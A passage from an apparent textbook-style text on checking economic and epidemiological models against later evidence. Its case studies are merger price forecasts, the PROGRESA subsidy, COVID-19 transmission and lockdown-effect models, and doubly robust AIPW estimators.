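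A forecast of prices after a merger depends on demand at prices that nobody has charged. Suppose two identical firms each have a price of 10 and a cost of 5, and each would lose 1.5% of its sales if both raised their prices by 1%. If that percentage is the same at every price, a merged firm that charges one price for both products will raise it to 15. If demand follows a straight line instead, the new price will be only 10.83. Sales, elasticities and costs before the merger are the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell the two demand curves apart using data from around the old price.

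### Swedish painkillers

In April 2009, Sweden's competition authority allowed GlaxoSmithKline to buy AstraZeneca's painkiller business. The two companies were the only sellers of over-the-counter paracetamol in the country. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) compared the outcome with a simulation they had run for the authority before it approved the deal.

Björnerstedt and Verboven had estimated two demand models. In one, shoppers buy a certain number of tablets, and in the other they spend a certain amount of money. Both fitted the data closely, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98, though these aren't strictly comparable because one model explained sales volumes and the other sales values. The first predicted that the merging firms would raise their prices by 13%, and the second predicted 34%. Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred the second, partly because of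 the costs it implied. Its average markup was 49% of the price, while the first model's was 16%. Cost information from the companies, which was not part of the sales data, was broadly in line with the 49% figure and showed that 16% was far too low.

The merging firms actually raised their prices by 42%. The preferred model did less well on the details:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol prices | +34% | +42% |
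| AstraZeneca brands | +21% | +43% |
| GlaxoSmithKline brands | +60% | +46% |
| Ibuprofen prices | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Aspirin prices | +0.8% | +11% |
| Paracetamol's market share | −7.1 points | −3.3 points |
| Ibuprofen's market share | +3.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Aspirin's market share | +3.3 points | −1.6 points |

The predicted average price rise was fairly accurate partly because the model underestimated the rise for one firm and overestimated it for the other. The demand formula, rather than anything in the sales data, requires a merged firm to have equal markups on all its products. The smaller firm started with lower markups, so the model predicted that it would raise its prices more.

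Pack sizes also changed at the time, because the medicines agency had ordered smaller ones. One popular product went from 30 tablets for 41.50 kronor to 20 tablets for 38.50, a 39% increase in the price per tablet. The companies blamed the cost of the smaller packs, but aspirin makers had to shrink their packs too, and their prices rose much less. In the 2016 version of the study, Björnerstedt and Verboven report a 40% price rise for the merging firms and consider higher costs and partial collusion as explanations for the model's errors.

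The authority approved the merger anyway. It expected the coming deregulation of pharmacies to attract new competitors, but few had arrived two years later. It also wrote that the simulation showed no significant price increases, which was true only in a scenario where the merger cut costs by about a quarter.

### Airline mergers

Simulations of airline mergers have a worse record. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated and actual fares for five American mergers from the 1980s and found that the standard method was not generally accurate. Most of the fare change it failed to explain came from the supply side, and Peters concluded that the airlines often had not competed as the model assumed. In a more favourable earlier version, which covered six mergers, Peters wrote that simulation could account for a large part of the price changes, though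 the results were quite sensitive to the choice of demand model.

Models often predict too much new competition after an airline merger because they treat rivals that don't already fly a route nonstop as typical airlines. Those rivals may have high costs on the route or little appeal to passengers, neither of which appears in the records. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) accounts for this selection and finds that doing so materially changes the predictions.

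Even the actual effect of a merger has to be estimated, because nobody observes what prices would have been without it. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, studied three mergers between large US airlines from 2008 to 2013. Fares on routes that both merging airlines had served seemed to fall by 4% to 7.5% relative to fares on similar routes the mergers did not affect. This estimate assumes that fares on the two sets of routes would have moved together without the mergers. The researchers' checks cast doubt on that assumption, and when they analysed changes in fares instead of levels, the effect almost disappeared.

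Even stable fares have more than one explanation. In Aryal and colleagues' simulations, the largest plausible cost savings would have lowered fares by 2.9% to 5.1% if the airlines had competed as before. Perhaps the savings were small, or perhaps they were large but the airlines competed less fiercely. A regulator would want to know which is true before approving another merger.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

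Randomised experiments provide a cleaner test of a structural model. In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. To evaluate it, the government randomly chose 320 villages to receive the payments first and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of parents' decisions about children and schooling to families who had not received the subsidy. They then used the model to predict the effect of the payments and compared the prediction with the experimental result.

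Nobody in their data had received a grant, so they inferred its likely effect from differences in children's wages. Consider a family with other income y and a child who could earn w. The family has y + w to spend if the child works and y if the child attends school. A grant of s for attendance raises the second amount to y + s. A family without a grant would face the same two amounts if its other income were y + s and its child could earn only w − s. Comparing families with different incomes and child wages can therefore show how a grant would affect attendance.

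The predictions closely tracked the experimental results. Todd and Wolpin consider this much better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because researchers often revise a model after seeing where earlier versions fit badly. They cite an earlier structural model by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, which predicted workers' responses to a one-off retirement bonus better than a simpler statistical model did. But unlike the Swedish forecast, the Mexican test wasn't blind, because the experiment had already taken place.

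The method also assumes that a peso of grant affects a family's decision as much as a peso of lost wages. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009) points out that money may be worth more or less to a family depending on whether the child is at school. Its model uses data from the villages with grants to estimate the two effects separately. This model, which leaves out decisions about family size, also reproduced the programme's effect on enrolment, but this is a weaker test because the model had been fitted to data from the experiment.

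Todd and Wolpin used their model to design a different schedule of payments, which they predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment supports that prediction only indirectly, because no village received the new schedule.

### When a wrong demand model still works

In *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024) ask when economists can rely on a structural model that is partly wrong. Their main example is estimating how prices affect sales. Simply comparing prices and sales can mislead because firms may charge more for products that people especially like. Economists therefore look for an instrument, a variable that changes the price but has no direct effect on demand, such as the cost of delivering beer from the brewery. They also include controls, such as a beer's brand.

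Their first result is about the model itself. Even someone who knew the truth and could choose the model's parameters could not guarantee roughly correct answers to every question about the effects of prices unless some setting of the parameters got those effects roughly right. The model could still be badly wrong about the controls.

An ordinary estimator is robust to mistakes about the controls only if it satisfies a condition that Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call strong exclusion. The estimator must use at least as many instruments based on outside variables, such as delivery costs, as there are parameters for the effects of prices. The average value of these instruments must not depend on the values of the controls. The estimator also usually can't use too many additional instruments built from the controls alone.

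For example, let x be a beer's strength, on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution, and let z be its delivery cost relative to the average. Suppose that

log sales = −2 × log price + x² + u

log price = z + v

z = 0.5(x² − 1) + w

where w has variance 1, and u and v are noise terms that may be correlated with each other but not with x or w. Very weak and very strong beers are popular, and they also tend to come from further away. An economist who assumes that strength has a straight-line effect, and uses x and z as instruments, will get a price coefficient that converges to −1.33 instead of −2. The estimate confuses part of the appeal of unusual beers with the effect of price. Subtracting from each beer's delivery cost the average for beers of the same strength leaves only w as the instrument. The coefficient then converges to −2, although the model is still wrong about strength.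 In a merger simulation, the wrong coefficient would imply that a one-product firm's cost was 25% of its price, when it was really 50%.

Andrews, Barahona and colleagues tested this with simulations based on an estimated model of American beer demand. When the fitted model was wrong only about the controls, the estimator with strong exclusion stayed close to the true average elasticity. The usual estimator became severely biased, more so than if the model had been correct and they had ignored the problem with prices. When the model was also badly wrong about how prices affect sales, neither estimator did well. Strong exclusion also leaves less variation to learn from, because it removes the part of an instrument related to the controls. When the model was nearly right about the controls, the usual estimator had smaller typical errors.

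They know of no published demand model for differentiated products that satisfies strong exclusion. The most common instruments are the characteristics of competing products, which are also controls. The Swedish study relied mainly on counts of other products, so it probably didn't satisfy the condition either, yet its average forecast was good. Without strong exclusion, an estimate may still be right, but a mistake about the controls could distort it.

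### How far reweighting can move an estimate

Economists often fit structural models by making certain averages in the model match those in the data, a technique called the generalised method of moments. If there are more averages than parameters, the model is over-identified and usually can't match them all exactly, so the economist has to decide how much weight to give each one. If the model is correct, any reasonable choice of weights gives the same estimates in large samples, but if it is wrong, the estimates approach a pseudo-true value that depends partly on the weights.

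Andrews, Chen and Tecchio surveyed 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used this or related methods. Twenty-two had over-identified models, and 14 of those reported no results with the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were correct. Some researchers chose weights by hand to emphasise what they cared about most. Only three papers reported a J-statistic, the standard measure of how badly an over-identified model misses the averages, relative to sampling noise.

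The J-statistic also shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio prove that if a researcher accepts a standard error up to √(1 + τ²) times the smallest one available, the estimates they can reach fill the range

most precise estimate ± τ × √J × its standard error

This holds in large samples when the model's errors are about as big as the sampling noise. Suppose two independent sources give elasticities of 2 and 3, each with a standard error of 0.3. Averaging them gives 2.5, with a standard error of 0.21, and √J is 2.36. Setting τ to 1 allows a standard error 41% larger, which gives a range from 2 to 3. The researcher could therefore report either source alone.

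If √J is above 1.96, a researcher who is free to choose any weights can reject any hypothesis at the usual 5% level. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio obtained J-statistics for six of the papers, including the three that had reported them. The standard test rejected only one model at the 5% level, but √J was above 1.96 in three of the six papers. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio don't suggest that anyone had manipulated the weights, but they recommend that researchers report J so that readers can see how much the choice of weights could have changed the results.

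A low J-statistic doesn't show that a model is right about causes. J is zero for the line fitted to the hospital records. Reweighting keeps the model's assumptions fixed, while sensitivity analysis varies them.

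## COVID-19 models checked against antibody surveys and rival models

In early 2020, governments had counts of COVID-19 deaths and confirmed cases, but they also needed to know how many people had been infected, how often the infection killed, and which restrictions worked. Epidemiologists estimated all three with models. Later antibody surveys measured some of the hidden quantities more directly, and other researchers refitted the models with different assumptions.

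### The SIR model

Most epidemic models are elaborations of the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. Let S and I be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infectious. Each day, a share βSI becomes infected and a share γI recovers, where β measures how easily the disease spreads and 1/γ is the average number of days for which someone is infectious. The reproduction number R is the average number of people each infectious person infects:

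R = βS/γ

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so R is about β/γ, a value known as R₀. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, R₀ is 3 and infections double every three and a half days. Infections stop rising when R falls to 1. This can happen because people have fewer contacts, which lowers β, or because two-thirds of them are immune, which lowers S to 1/3.

Official figures contain neither S nor I. Apart from delays, the model connects infections to the figures through two more unknowns:

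deaths = infections × infection fatality rate

confirmed cases = infections × share detected

The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people who die, including those never tested. Doubling the number of infections while halving both the fatality rate and the share of infections detected would leave deaths and confirmed cases unchanged.

Suppose a city of 10 million people has had 100 deaths. With a fatality rate of 1%, about 10,000 people have been infected, or 0.1% of the city. With a rate of 0.01%, a million have been infected, or 10%. In the second case, the epidemic must have started about 23 days earlier and gone unnoticed because it had killed hardly anyone. Immunity is now slowing it slightly, so infections double every 4.1 days instead of every 3.5. That difference is too small to detect in a few weeks of noisy death counts, especially when R₀ is also unknown, so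 the two explanations are close to observationally equivalent.

### Half the country, or hardly anyone

In March 2020, José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at Oxford fitted an SIR model to the first reported deaths in Britain and Italy. According to the University of Oxford (2020), the same deaths could be explained either by many infections and a very small group at risk of severe disease, or by few infections and a larger group at risk. If 0.1% of people were at risk, the model implied that 68% of the British population could have been infected by 19 March. If 1% were at risk, it implied 36% to 40%.

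Several experts who commented for the Science Media Centre recognized that the model's fit couldn't show how much of the population had been exposed. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute said the analysis had to assume the share at risk because the deaths couldn't determine it. Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, said a model in which much of the population had been exposed could fit the epidemic curve very well. Mark Woolhouse, also at Edinburgh, said a second wave would be much less likely if the high figures were right.

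*SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (Ward, Atchison and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 100,000 adults. It estimates that 6% had antibodies by mid-July 2020, four months after the date in the Oxford scenarios. Some infected people never develop detectable antibodies, and others lose them. But the survey would have had to miss more than nine in ten past infections to be consistent with the 68% scenario, and five in six to be consistent with the 36% scenario.

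Swab tests, which detect current infections rather than antibodies, also provide evidence against the more extreme scenario, in which only 0.1% of people were at risk of severe disease. The infection fatality rate could not have been above 0.1% in that scenario. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* compared deaths in England with repeated swab surveys and estimated a rate of 0.67% for 2020. This estimate doesn't rule out the scenario with 1% at risk, so the case against that scenario depends on the antibody survey.

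Both scenarios were therefore wrong about the share of people infected, although they matched the early deaths. The Oxford group's main conclusion, that Britain urgently needed antibody testing, was right.

### Using travel to find hidden infections

Sometimes a second kind of data can separate quantities that the case counts confuse. Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated how many infections in China went unreported before the government restricted travel on 23 January 2020. Let α be the share of infections that were reported, μ the contagiousness of an unreported infection relative to a reported one, and D the average number of days for which people are infectious. In their model,

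R = βD × (α + (1 − α)μ)

The best estimates were a transmission rate (β) of 1.12 and an infectious period (D) of 3.47 days, with 14% of infections reported (α) and unreported infections 55% as contagious as reported ones (μ). Together these give a reproductive number (R) of 2.38. But R would be the same if half of all infections were reported and unreported ones were only 23% as contagious, so growth in cases can't show which is correct.

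Li and colleagues modelled 375 cities at once, using phone-location data on travel between them. People with unreported infections can carry the virus to a new city and start an outbreak there, so the locations of reported cases provide evidence about unreported infections. When the researchers made unreported infections non-contagious in the model, only one city had more than ten cases by 23 January, compared with ten cities in reality.

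The fitted model reproduced the range of daily cases well, but two other checks gave better evidence. First, the method could tell a high α with a low μ from the reverse in artificial outbreaks. The researchers had generated these outbreaks with their own model, so this test shows only that the method works if the model is right. Second, the infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported the estimate that 86% of infections were unreported.

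That estimate applies only to one place and fortnight. For the period just after 23 January, when testing was quicker and people were more alert, Li and colleagues estimated that 65% of infections were reported. They were less certain about absolute numbers, estimating about 13,000 new infections in Wuhan over the earlier fortnight, with a 95% interval from 3,000 to 23,000.

### Antibody surveys need models too

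Manaus, Brazil, had one of the world's worst first waves. Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested monthly samples from blood donors there. After correcting for test errors and the donors' age and sex, they estimated that 52.5% of people had antibodies in June. By October, only 25.8% of donors tested positive.

The number of people who have ever been infected can't fall, so the drop in positive antibody tests in Manaus during July and August meant that some previously infected people must have stopped testing positive. In patients whom Buss and colleagues tested twice, the antibody signal halved about every 106 days. The October result of 25.8% therefore left out an unknown number of people who had once been positive. To estimate that number, the researchers assumed that people lose detectable antibodies at an exponential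 rate and that Manaus had few new infections in July and August. They calculated the rate of loss from the drop in positive tests during those months. Adding the lost positives back raised the October estimate to 76% (95% interval 67% to 98%). They advised caution because this figure depends on the exponential assumption.

*Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys* reanalysed the same surveys, using antibody levels measured in recovered patients to calculate how long people take to test negative. This assumes that those patients' peak antibody levels were typical, but donors who never felt ill may have had different peaks.

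Blood donors may also not be representative of the population. A random survey of 250 people in Manaus households found antibodies in only 14% in June, when the blood-donor estimate was 52.5%. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Buss and colleagues attribute it partly to the survey's less sensitive test, but to explain the whole gap, that test would have had to miss almost three-quarters of the people with antibodies.

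Death counts allow a rough check without antibody tests. By 1 October, Manaus had recorded 1,193 confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people, or about 0.12% of its population, even though its residents are young. So the Oxford scenario in which only 0.1% of people were at risk could not have been true there.

The British conclusion holds however these problems are resolved. Even if the survey missed half of all past infections, only 12% of people in England would have been infected by July, far below both scenarios. The uncertainty in Manaus is large enough to affect estimates of how much immunity stops an epidemic.

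### How much immunity is enough?

In the basic SIR model with an R₀ of 3, infections start to decline once 67% of people are immune. This share is called the herd immunity threshold. In 2020, Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued that it could be as low as 10% to 20%, because some people are much more likely than others to catch the virus. The most susceptible tend to catch it first, and those who remain are harder to infect.

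The size of this effect depends on the coefficient of variation of susceptibility, c, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, then once the uninfected share has fallen to S, the average susceptibility of those people has fallen to S raised to the power c². The reproduction number is then R₀ times S to the power 1 + c², and setting it to 1 gives

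threshold = 1 − (1/R₀)^(1/(1 + c²))

For an R₀ of 3, this model gives the following results:

| Variation in susceptibility (c) | Threshold | Total infected if nobody takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |

The total is higher than the threshold because infections continue as the epidemic declines. All three epidemics grow at the same rate at first, so early data can't show which row is correct. Later data could in principle, since growth slows sooner when susceptibility varies more. But growth also slows when people become more careful, and a model that underestimates their caution will overestimate c.

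England needed a second national lockdown in November 2020 and a third that winter, so the first wave had not left it with enough immunity to end the epidemic. This doesn't rule out a herd immunity threshold as low as 10%, because only about 6% of people in England had antibodies after the first wave.

Manaus had a second wave too, after an estimated 76% of its people had been infected. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, a study of eight Brazilian cities, reports that the new Gamma variant dominated this wave and that reinfections could push the estimated number of infections above the number of people. If 76% was roughly right, the city had passed every threshold in the table, including the one for a population without any variation. The second wave is therefore weak evidence about which threshold was correct. It is evidence against the assumption in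 all three rows that people who have recovered stay immune, even to new variants.

The first wave in Manaus is a better test. If c were 2, at most 33% of people would have been infected, even without any precautions. The blood-donor surveys imply that at least 44% had been infected by July, even though people took some precautions. If c were 1, up to 67% could have been infected, so the surveys are compatible with moderate variation. They are evidence against thresholds as low as 20% in Manaus, unless the household survey was more accurate.

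### Which restriction gets the credit?

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London tried to estimate how much each type of restriction had reduced transmission in 11 European countries by early May 2020. They considered five: advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. Their model inferred infections from deaths and assumed that

R = R₀ × e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅x₅)

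where each x changes from 0 to 1 when a restriction begins, and each a is the size of its effect. R could therefore change only on the days when restrictions began. Each effect was the same in every country, except that the last restriction introduced in a country could have an additional effect specific to that country. The model fitted the deaths well and credited lockdown with cutting transmission by 81%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 87%.

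Sweden had no lockdown, but its deaths also fell. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the model in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. By its estimates, banning public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

The model attributed most of the fall in Sweden's R to the events ban because that ban came last. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and earlier versions of the Imperial code had used the first date. Sweden also moved older students to online teaching but kept schools open for younger children, so it isn't obvious whether to count its schools as closed. Soltesz and colleagues tried different combinations of these definitions. The estimated course of R was similar each time, but the model attributed most of the fall to whichever restriction came last, which could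 be the events ban, the school closure or the advice on distancing.

The timing of the restrictions makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Suppose R falls from 3.5 to 0.7 just after a country bans events and orders a lockdown on the same day. Together, the two measures cut transmission by 80%, but the data would be identical whether the lockdown did all of it or each measure cut transmission by about 55%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. In *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) note that all the restrictions in the 11 countries began within 22 days, and most within a single week. They calculated that even under ideal conditions, the variance of the estimated combined effect could be 6 to 20 times smaller than that of any one restriction's estimated effect.

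When the data can't show how much each restriction reduced transmission, the prior has a large influence on the estimates. The Imperial model's prior favoured attributing most of the reduction to one restriction. Gustafsson and colleagues compared two combinations of effects with the same total, and found that the prior density was about 28,000 times higher when one effect was large and the others were close to zero than when all the effects were equal.

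Flaxman's team replied that they aimed to find out what had worked in most countries. They accepted that the model needed a large country-specific effect for Sweden. They also accepted that data from a single country can't separate the effects of the restrictions, but argued that data from all 11 countries together could. In a version of the model without country-specific effects, they put the probability that lockdown was the most effective restriction at 76%. When they analysed each country separately and combined the results, the probability was 96%.

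They also ran simulations in which one restriction cut transmission by about 59% and the others by 5%, all on the real dates. The model identified the effective restriction even when another influence, omitted from the model, also reduced transmission. But that influence began at a random time. In March 2020, people were probably most likely to change their behaviour when governments were acting, because both were responding to the same news. The simulations didn't test an influence with that timing, which would be a confounder, like severity in the hospital example.

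A different Imperial model, built for American states, allowed for such changes by linking R to phone data on people's movements instead of to government orders. When another group of statisticians applied it to the European countries, it fitted the daily deaths about as well as the first model, and slightly better by standard criteria. For Britain, it estimated that R had fallen from 4.5 to about 1.5 (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2) before lockdown began, which would mean that lockdown accounted for much less of the fall. But the group did not conclude that lockdown had no effect. Restrictions themselves reduce movement, so a model based on movement can't easily separate the effect of orders from that of voluntary caution.

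### Testing eight models on unseen countries

In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020), Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues compared eight models, including Flaxman's, on data from 41 countries. They checked how well each model predicted cases and deaths in six places left out of the fitting. Then they removed one restriction at a time from the data and measured how much the estimated effects of the others changed. If an estimate changes a lot when a known influence is removed, unrecorded influences may also be distorting it.

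The models predicted the unseen places about equally well, but the stability of their estimates differed considerably. Models that let transmission vary randomly from day to day predicted better and gave more stable estimates, probably because they could treat an unexplained fall in transmission as noise instead of attributing it to a restriction. Flaxman's model didn't allow this variation. Predictive accuracy therefore helped somewhat in choosing between models, but it couldn't have ranked them by how much hidden influences distorted their estimates.

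Across the remaining six models, closing schools and universities together had one of the largest effects, while stay-at-home orders had one of the smallest. This doesn't directly contradict the 81% figure, because the two estimates measure different things. Sharma and colleagues treated business closures as separate restrictions, whereas none of Flaxman's five categories was specifically for business closures. Sharma and colleagues also proved that, if a restriction's effect depends on what else is in force, their models estimate its average additional effect in the situations where governments used it. Countries almost always ordered people to stay at home when several other restrictions were already in place, so these orders could have added little there and still have a large effect in a country with no other restrictions.

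As with the job-programme estimates, the models can agree and still all share an error, such as attributing to school closures the effect of voluntary caution that began at the same time. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as causal.

### When did infections start to fall in England?

Another Imperial team, led by Edward Knock, built a far more detailed model of the epidemic in England, with 684 compartments for each of seven regions. They concluded that only full lockdowns had brought R below 1. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model and changed some of its assumptions.

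In the original model, the contact rate followed straight lines that could bend on only 12 dates, mostly those of government announcements or changes in policy. Wood and Wit replaced these lines with a flexible curve. They also corrected some of the delays. For instance, the original used 4 days as the mean time from first symptoms to hospital, but its source gave that figure as a median. Wood and Wit used a mean of 6.5 days, which implies that people arriving in hospital had caught the virus earlier than the original model implied.

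In the original model, estimated R was well above 1 in every region on the eve of the first lockdown. With only the flexible curve added, it was around 1. With the delays corrected too, estimated R was below 1 and infections were already declining some days before the lockdown began on 24 March.

A good visual fit was weak evidence for the original model, partly because the model was fitted with a particle filter. This method runs many random simulations and repeatedly keeps those closest to the latest data, which can keep even a poor model close to the observations. Wood and Wit point out that a proper check would simulate the whole epidemic from the fitted model without such corrections, and that the original report didn't include one. Their own version, which had no such corrections, fitted some of the hospital data imperfectly.

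More direct evidence supports Wood and Wit's dates. In a random survey, people with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started. Counting back from these reported dates, Wood and Wit found that infections peaked about nine days before the first lockdown, and that R fell below 1 about four days before it. People may misremember dates, and many infected people have no symptoms, but this estimate doesn't depend on the Imperial model or on death data.

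If the dates are right, the lockdown can't have caused R's first fall below 1, but the dates don't show how much further it reduced transmission. In Wood and Wit's estimates, R kept falling after the lockdown began and later rose again while it was still in force. They would expect this pattern only if lockdown worked. At first, most infected people were at home and could infect only their households. Once the virus had spread through those households, key workers, who still had more contacts, made up a growing share of the infected, so R rose.

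Knock's team also used their model to estimate how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. Wood and Wit argue that the model can't be used for this, because its contact rate combines the effects of restrictions with those of the weather and everything else that changed. They add that nobody can determine what brought R below 1, since the government introduced new measures every few days that March. But even if R fell below 1 without a lockdown, an earlier lockdown could still have saved many lives by preventing infections in the weeks when R was high.

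### Nine methods on the German data

Germany's official evaluation, StopptCOVID, covered a longer period, March 2020 to August 2021. It fitted a regression to the reproduction number in each state, with 51 variables for restrictions plus terms for vaccination and the seasons. The regression accounted for 83% of the variance. Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2025) reproduced this fit in *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* and then reanalysed the data with nine methods.

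They found that the model's errors on neighbouring days were strongly correlated. A standard statistic, which is about 2 for independent errors, was 0.2 or less in every state, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between one day's error and the next. For estimating the effect of a restriction that stays in force for months, 549 days with such errors contain roughly as much information as 29 independent days. The official confidence intervals did not account for this correlation and were much too narrow.

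Many restrictions also started and ended together, so their separate effects were hard to estimate. Restrictions in public spaces had the most consistent association with lower transmission, but one of the more reliable methods found that they had almost no effect, and others attributed more of the reduction to physical distancing. With realistic uncertainty intervals, Müller and colleagues could not tell whether stricter versions of a measure worked better than milder ones.

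The official model also fitted best when restrictions were assumed to take effect one day before they began. Governments may have acted when people were already becoming more careful, or the dates of infection may have been slightly wrong. Either could distort the estimated effects of the restrictions.

The effect of vaccination was easier to detect. Eight of the nine methods indicated that it reduced transmission, and a corrected version of one implied that it prevented about 75% of infections, roughly in line with clinical trials and other studies. The German data were therefore of some use for finding causes, but the effects of most restrictions were too hard to separate.

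### Refuted conclusions and fragile ones

A direct measurement, such as a survey, can show that a conclusion about a hidden quantity is false. A rival model can show that the conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption, but the rival may be wrong too.

| Model | Fit to the data | Hidden estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 0.1% at risk | Matched early deaths | 68% of Britain infected by 19 March 2020 | Refuted by the English antibody survey and swab tests |
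| Oxford, 1% at risk | Matched the same deaths | 36% to 40% infected | Refuted by the antibody survey |
| Li and colleagues | Matched daily cases | 14% of infections reported | Supported by tests on evacuees |
| Imperial, 11 countries | Matched daily deaths | Lockdown cut transmission by 81% | Fragile |
| Imperial, with movement data | Matched the same deaths slightly better | R in Britain about 1.5 just before lockdown | Fragile |
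| Imperial, England | Close, with help from the filter | R above 1 until lockdown | Contradicted by survey dates of symptoms |
| German official model | Explained 83% of variance | Precise effects for many restrictions | Precision refuted, most effects fragile |

The true effect of lockdowns could still have been large, even though the 81% estimate is fragile. Suppose a better analysis gave a 95% interval from 0% to 80%. That interval includes effects large enough to stop an epidemic, so it would be a mistake to report "no significant effect" and conclude that lockdowns don't work. A government deciding in March 2020 could reasonably have chosen a lockdown based on that interval, because infections would have kept doubling while it waited for a more precise estimate.

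Fitting more models to the same data is unlikely to narrow such an interval much. Müller and colleagues recommend that governments leave enough time before and after each new measure to observe its effect. They also suggest including a control group when the expected costs and benefits are about equal. For example, a government unsure whether to close outdoor markets could close them in a random half of its districts and compare infections with those in the other half.

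## Estimators that tolerate one wrong model out of two

The COVID-19 models had to describe how infections spread, how long people took to fall ill and how many died, even when the question was about a single restriction. A mistake in any of these parts could change the answer. Semiparametric estimation avoids some of this risk. The analyst chooses the estimand, then works out which features of the data it depends on and models only those, so the rest of the distribution can take almost any shape.

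An average causal effect depends on very few features of the data. If the records include every confounder, an analyst can estimate the effect from two models and get the right answer even if one is wrong.

### The outcome model and the propensity score

Suppose we want to estimate the average outcome if everyone received a treatment. (Subtracting the corresponding average for no treatment gives the average effect.) The records show each person's characteristics X, whether they had the treatment (T is 1 or 0), and their outcome Y. They don't show what an untreated person's outcome would have been with the treatment. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) note in *Comment* that this problem is equivalent to estimating the average answer to a survey question that some people skipped.

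Analysts can fill the gap with either of two models:

m(x) = average outcome of treated people with characteristics x

π(x) = probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment

The two models are an outcome model, which predicts a person's outcome from their treatment and characteristics x, and a propensity score π(x), which is the probability that someone with those characteristics is treated. To estimate the average outcome if everyone were treated, an analyst can use the outcome model to predict each person's outcome under treatment and average the predictions. Alternatively, the analyst can average the outcomes of treated people, weighting each by 1/π(x). A treated person who had a one-in-five chance of treatment then counts five times, to represent themselves and four similar people who went untreated. Both approaches assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and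 that people of every kind have some chance of treatment, which is called overlap.

The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator (AIPW) uses both models. If m̂ and π̂ are the fitted versions, it is the average over everyone, treated or not, of

m̂(X) + (T/π̂(X)) × (Y − m̂(X))

The first term is the prediction. The second corrects it with the prediction errors of treated people, weighted to represent the whole population. The statisticians Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published a general version in 1994. According to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007), survey statisticians had proposed the version for a simple average in 1976.

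Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size. With the treatment, the first group's outcomes would average 10 and the second's 20, so the true average is 15. Doctors treat 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Most treated people therefore come from the second group, and their average outcome is 18. An analyst who ignores the groups might use 18 as the prediction for everyone and 0.5 as everyone's propensity score, since doctors treat half of the population. Both models are wrong for both groups. In large samples, AIPW gives:

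| Outcome model | Propensity score | First group | Second group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (18 for everyone) | Right | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 14.8 | 21.2 | 18 |

In the top row, the prediction for the first group is 8 too high. Only a fifth of that group has recorded outcomes under treatment, but each of those people counts five times, so the correction is −8. In the middle row, the prediction errors average zero in each group, so the analyst's weights don't matter. Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it tolerates an error in either one of its two models.

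### Why the two errors multiply

Consider only people with characteristics x. A share π of them have the treatment, and their prediction errors average m − m̂. The AIPW formula therefore averages m̂ + (π/π̂)(m − m̂) for these people, when it should average m. The difference is

error at x = (m̂ − m) × (π̂ − π)/π̂

and the bias of the estimate is the average of this over the population. In the bottom row of the table, the errors are 8 × 0.3/0.5 = 4.8 for the first group and (−2) × (−0.3)/0.5 = 1.2 for the second. Their average is 3, which is the gap between 18 and 15.

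If either model is right everywhere, the product of the two models' errors is zero. Two slightly wrong models can also give an accurate estimate, because the product of two small errors is much smaller than either error. If the predictions and the propensity scores are all within 10% of their true values, the estimate is off by at most about 1%.

But the correction divides by π̂, so propensity scores that are much too low can greatly increase the error. Without the correction, the error at x would be m̂ − m. The correction multiplies this by 1 − π/π̂, which makes it smaller only if π̂ is more than half of the true π. If the true chance of treatment is 10% and the fitted one is 1%, the error becomes nine times as large and changes sign.

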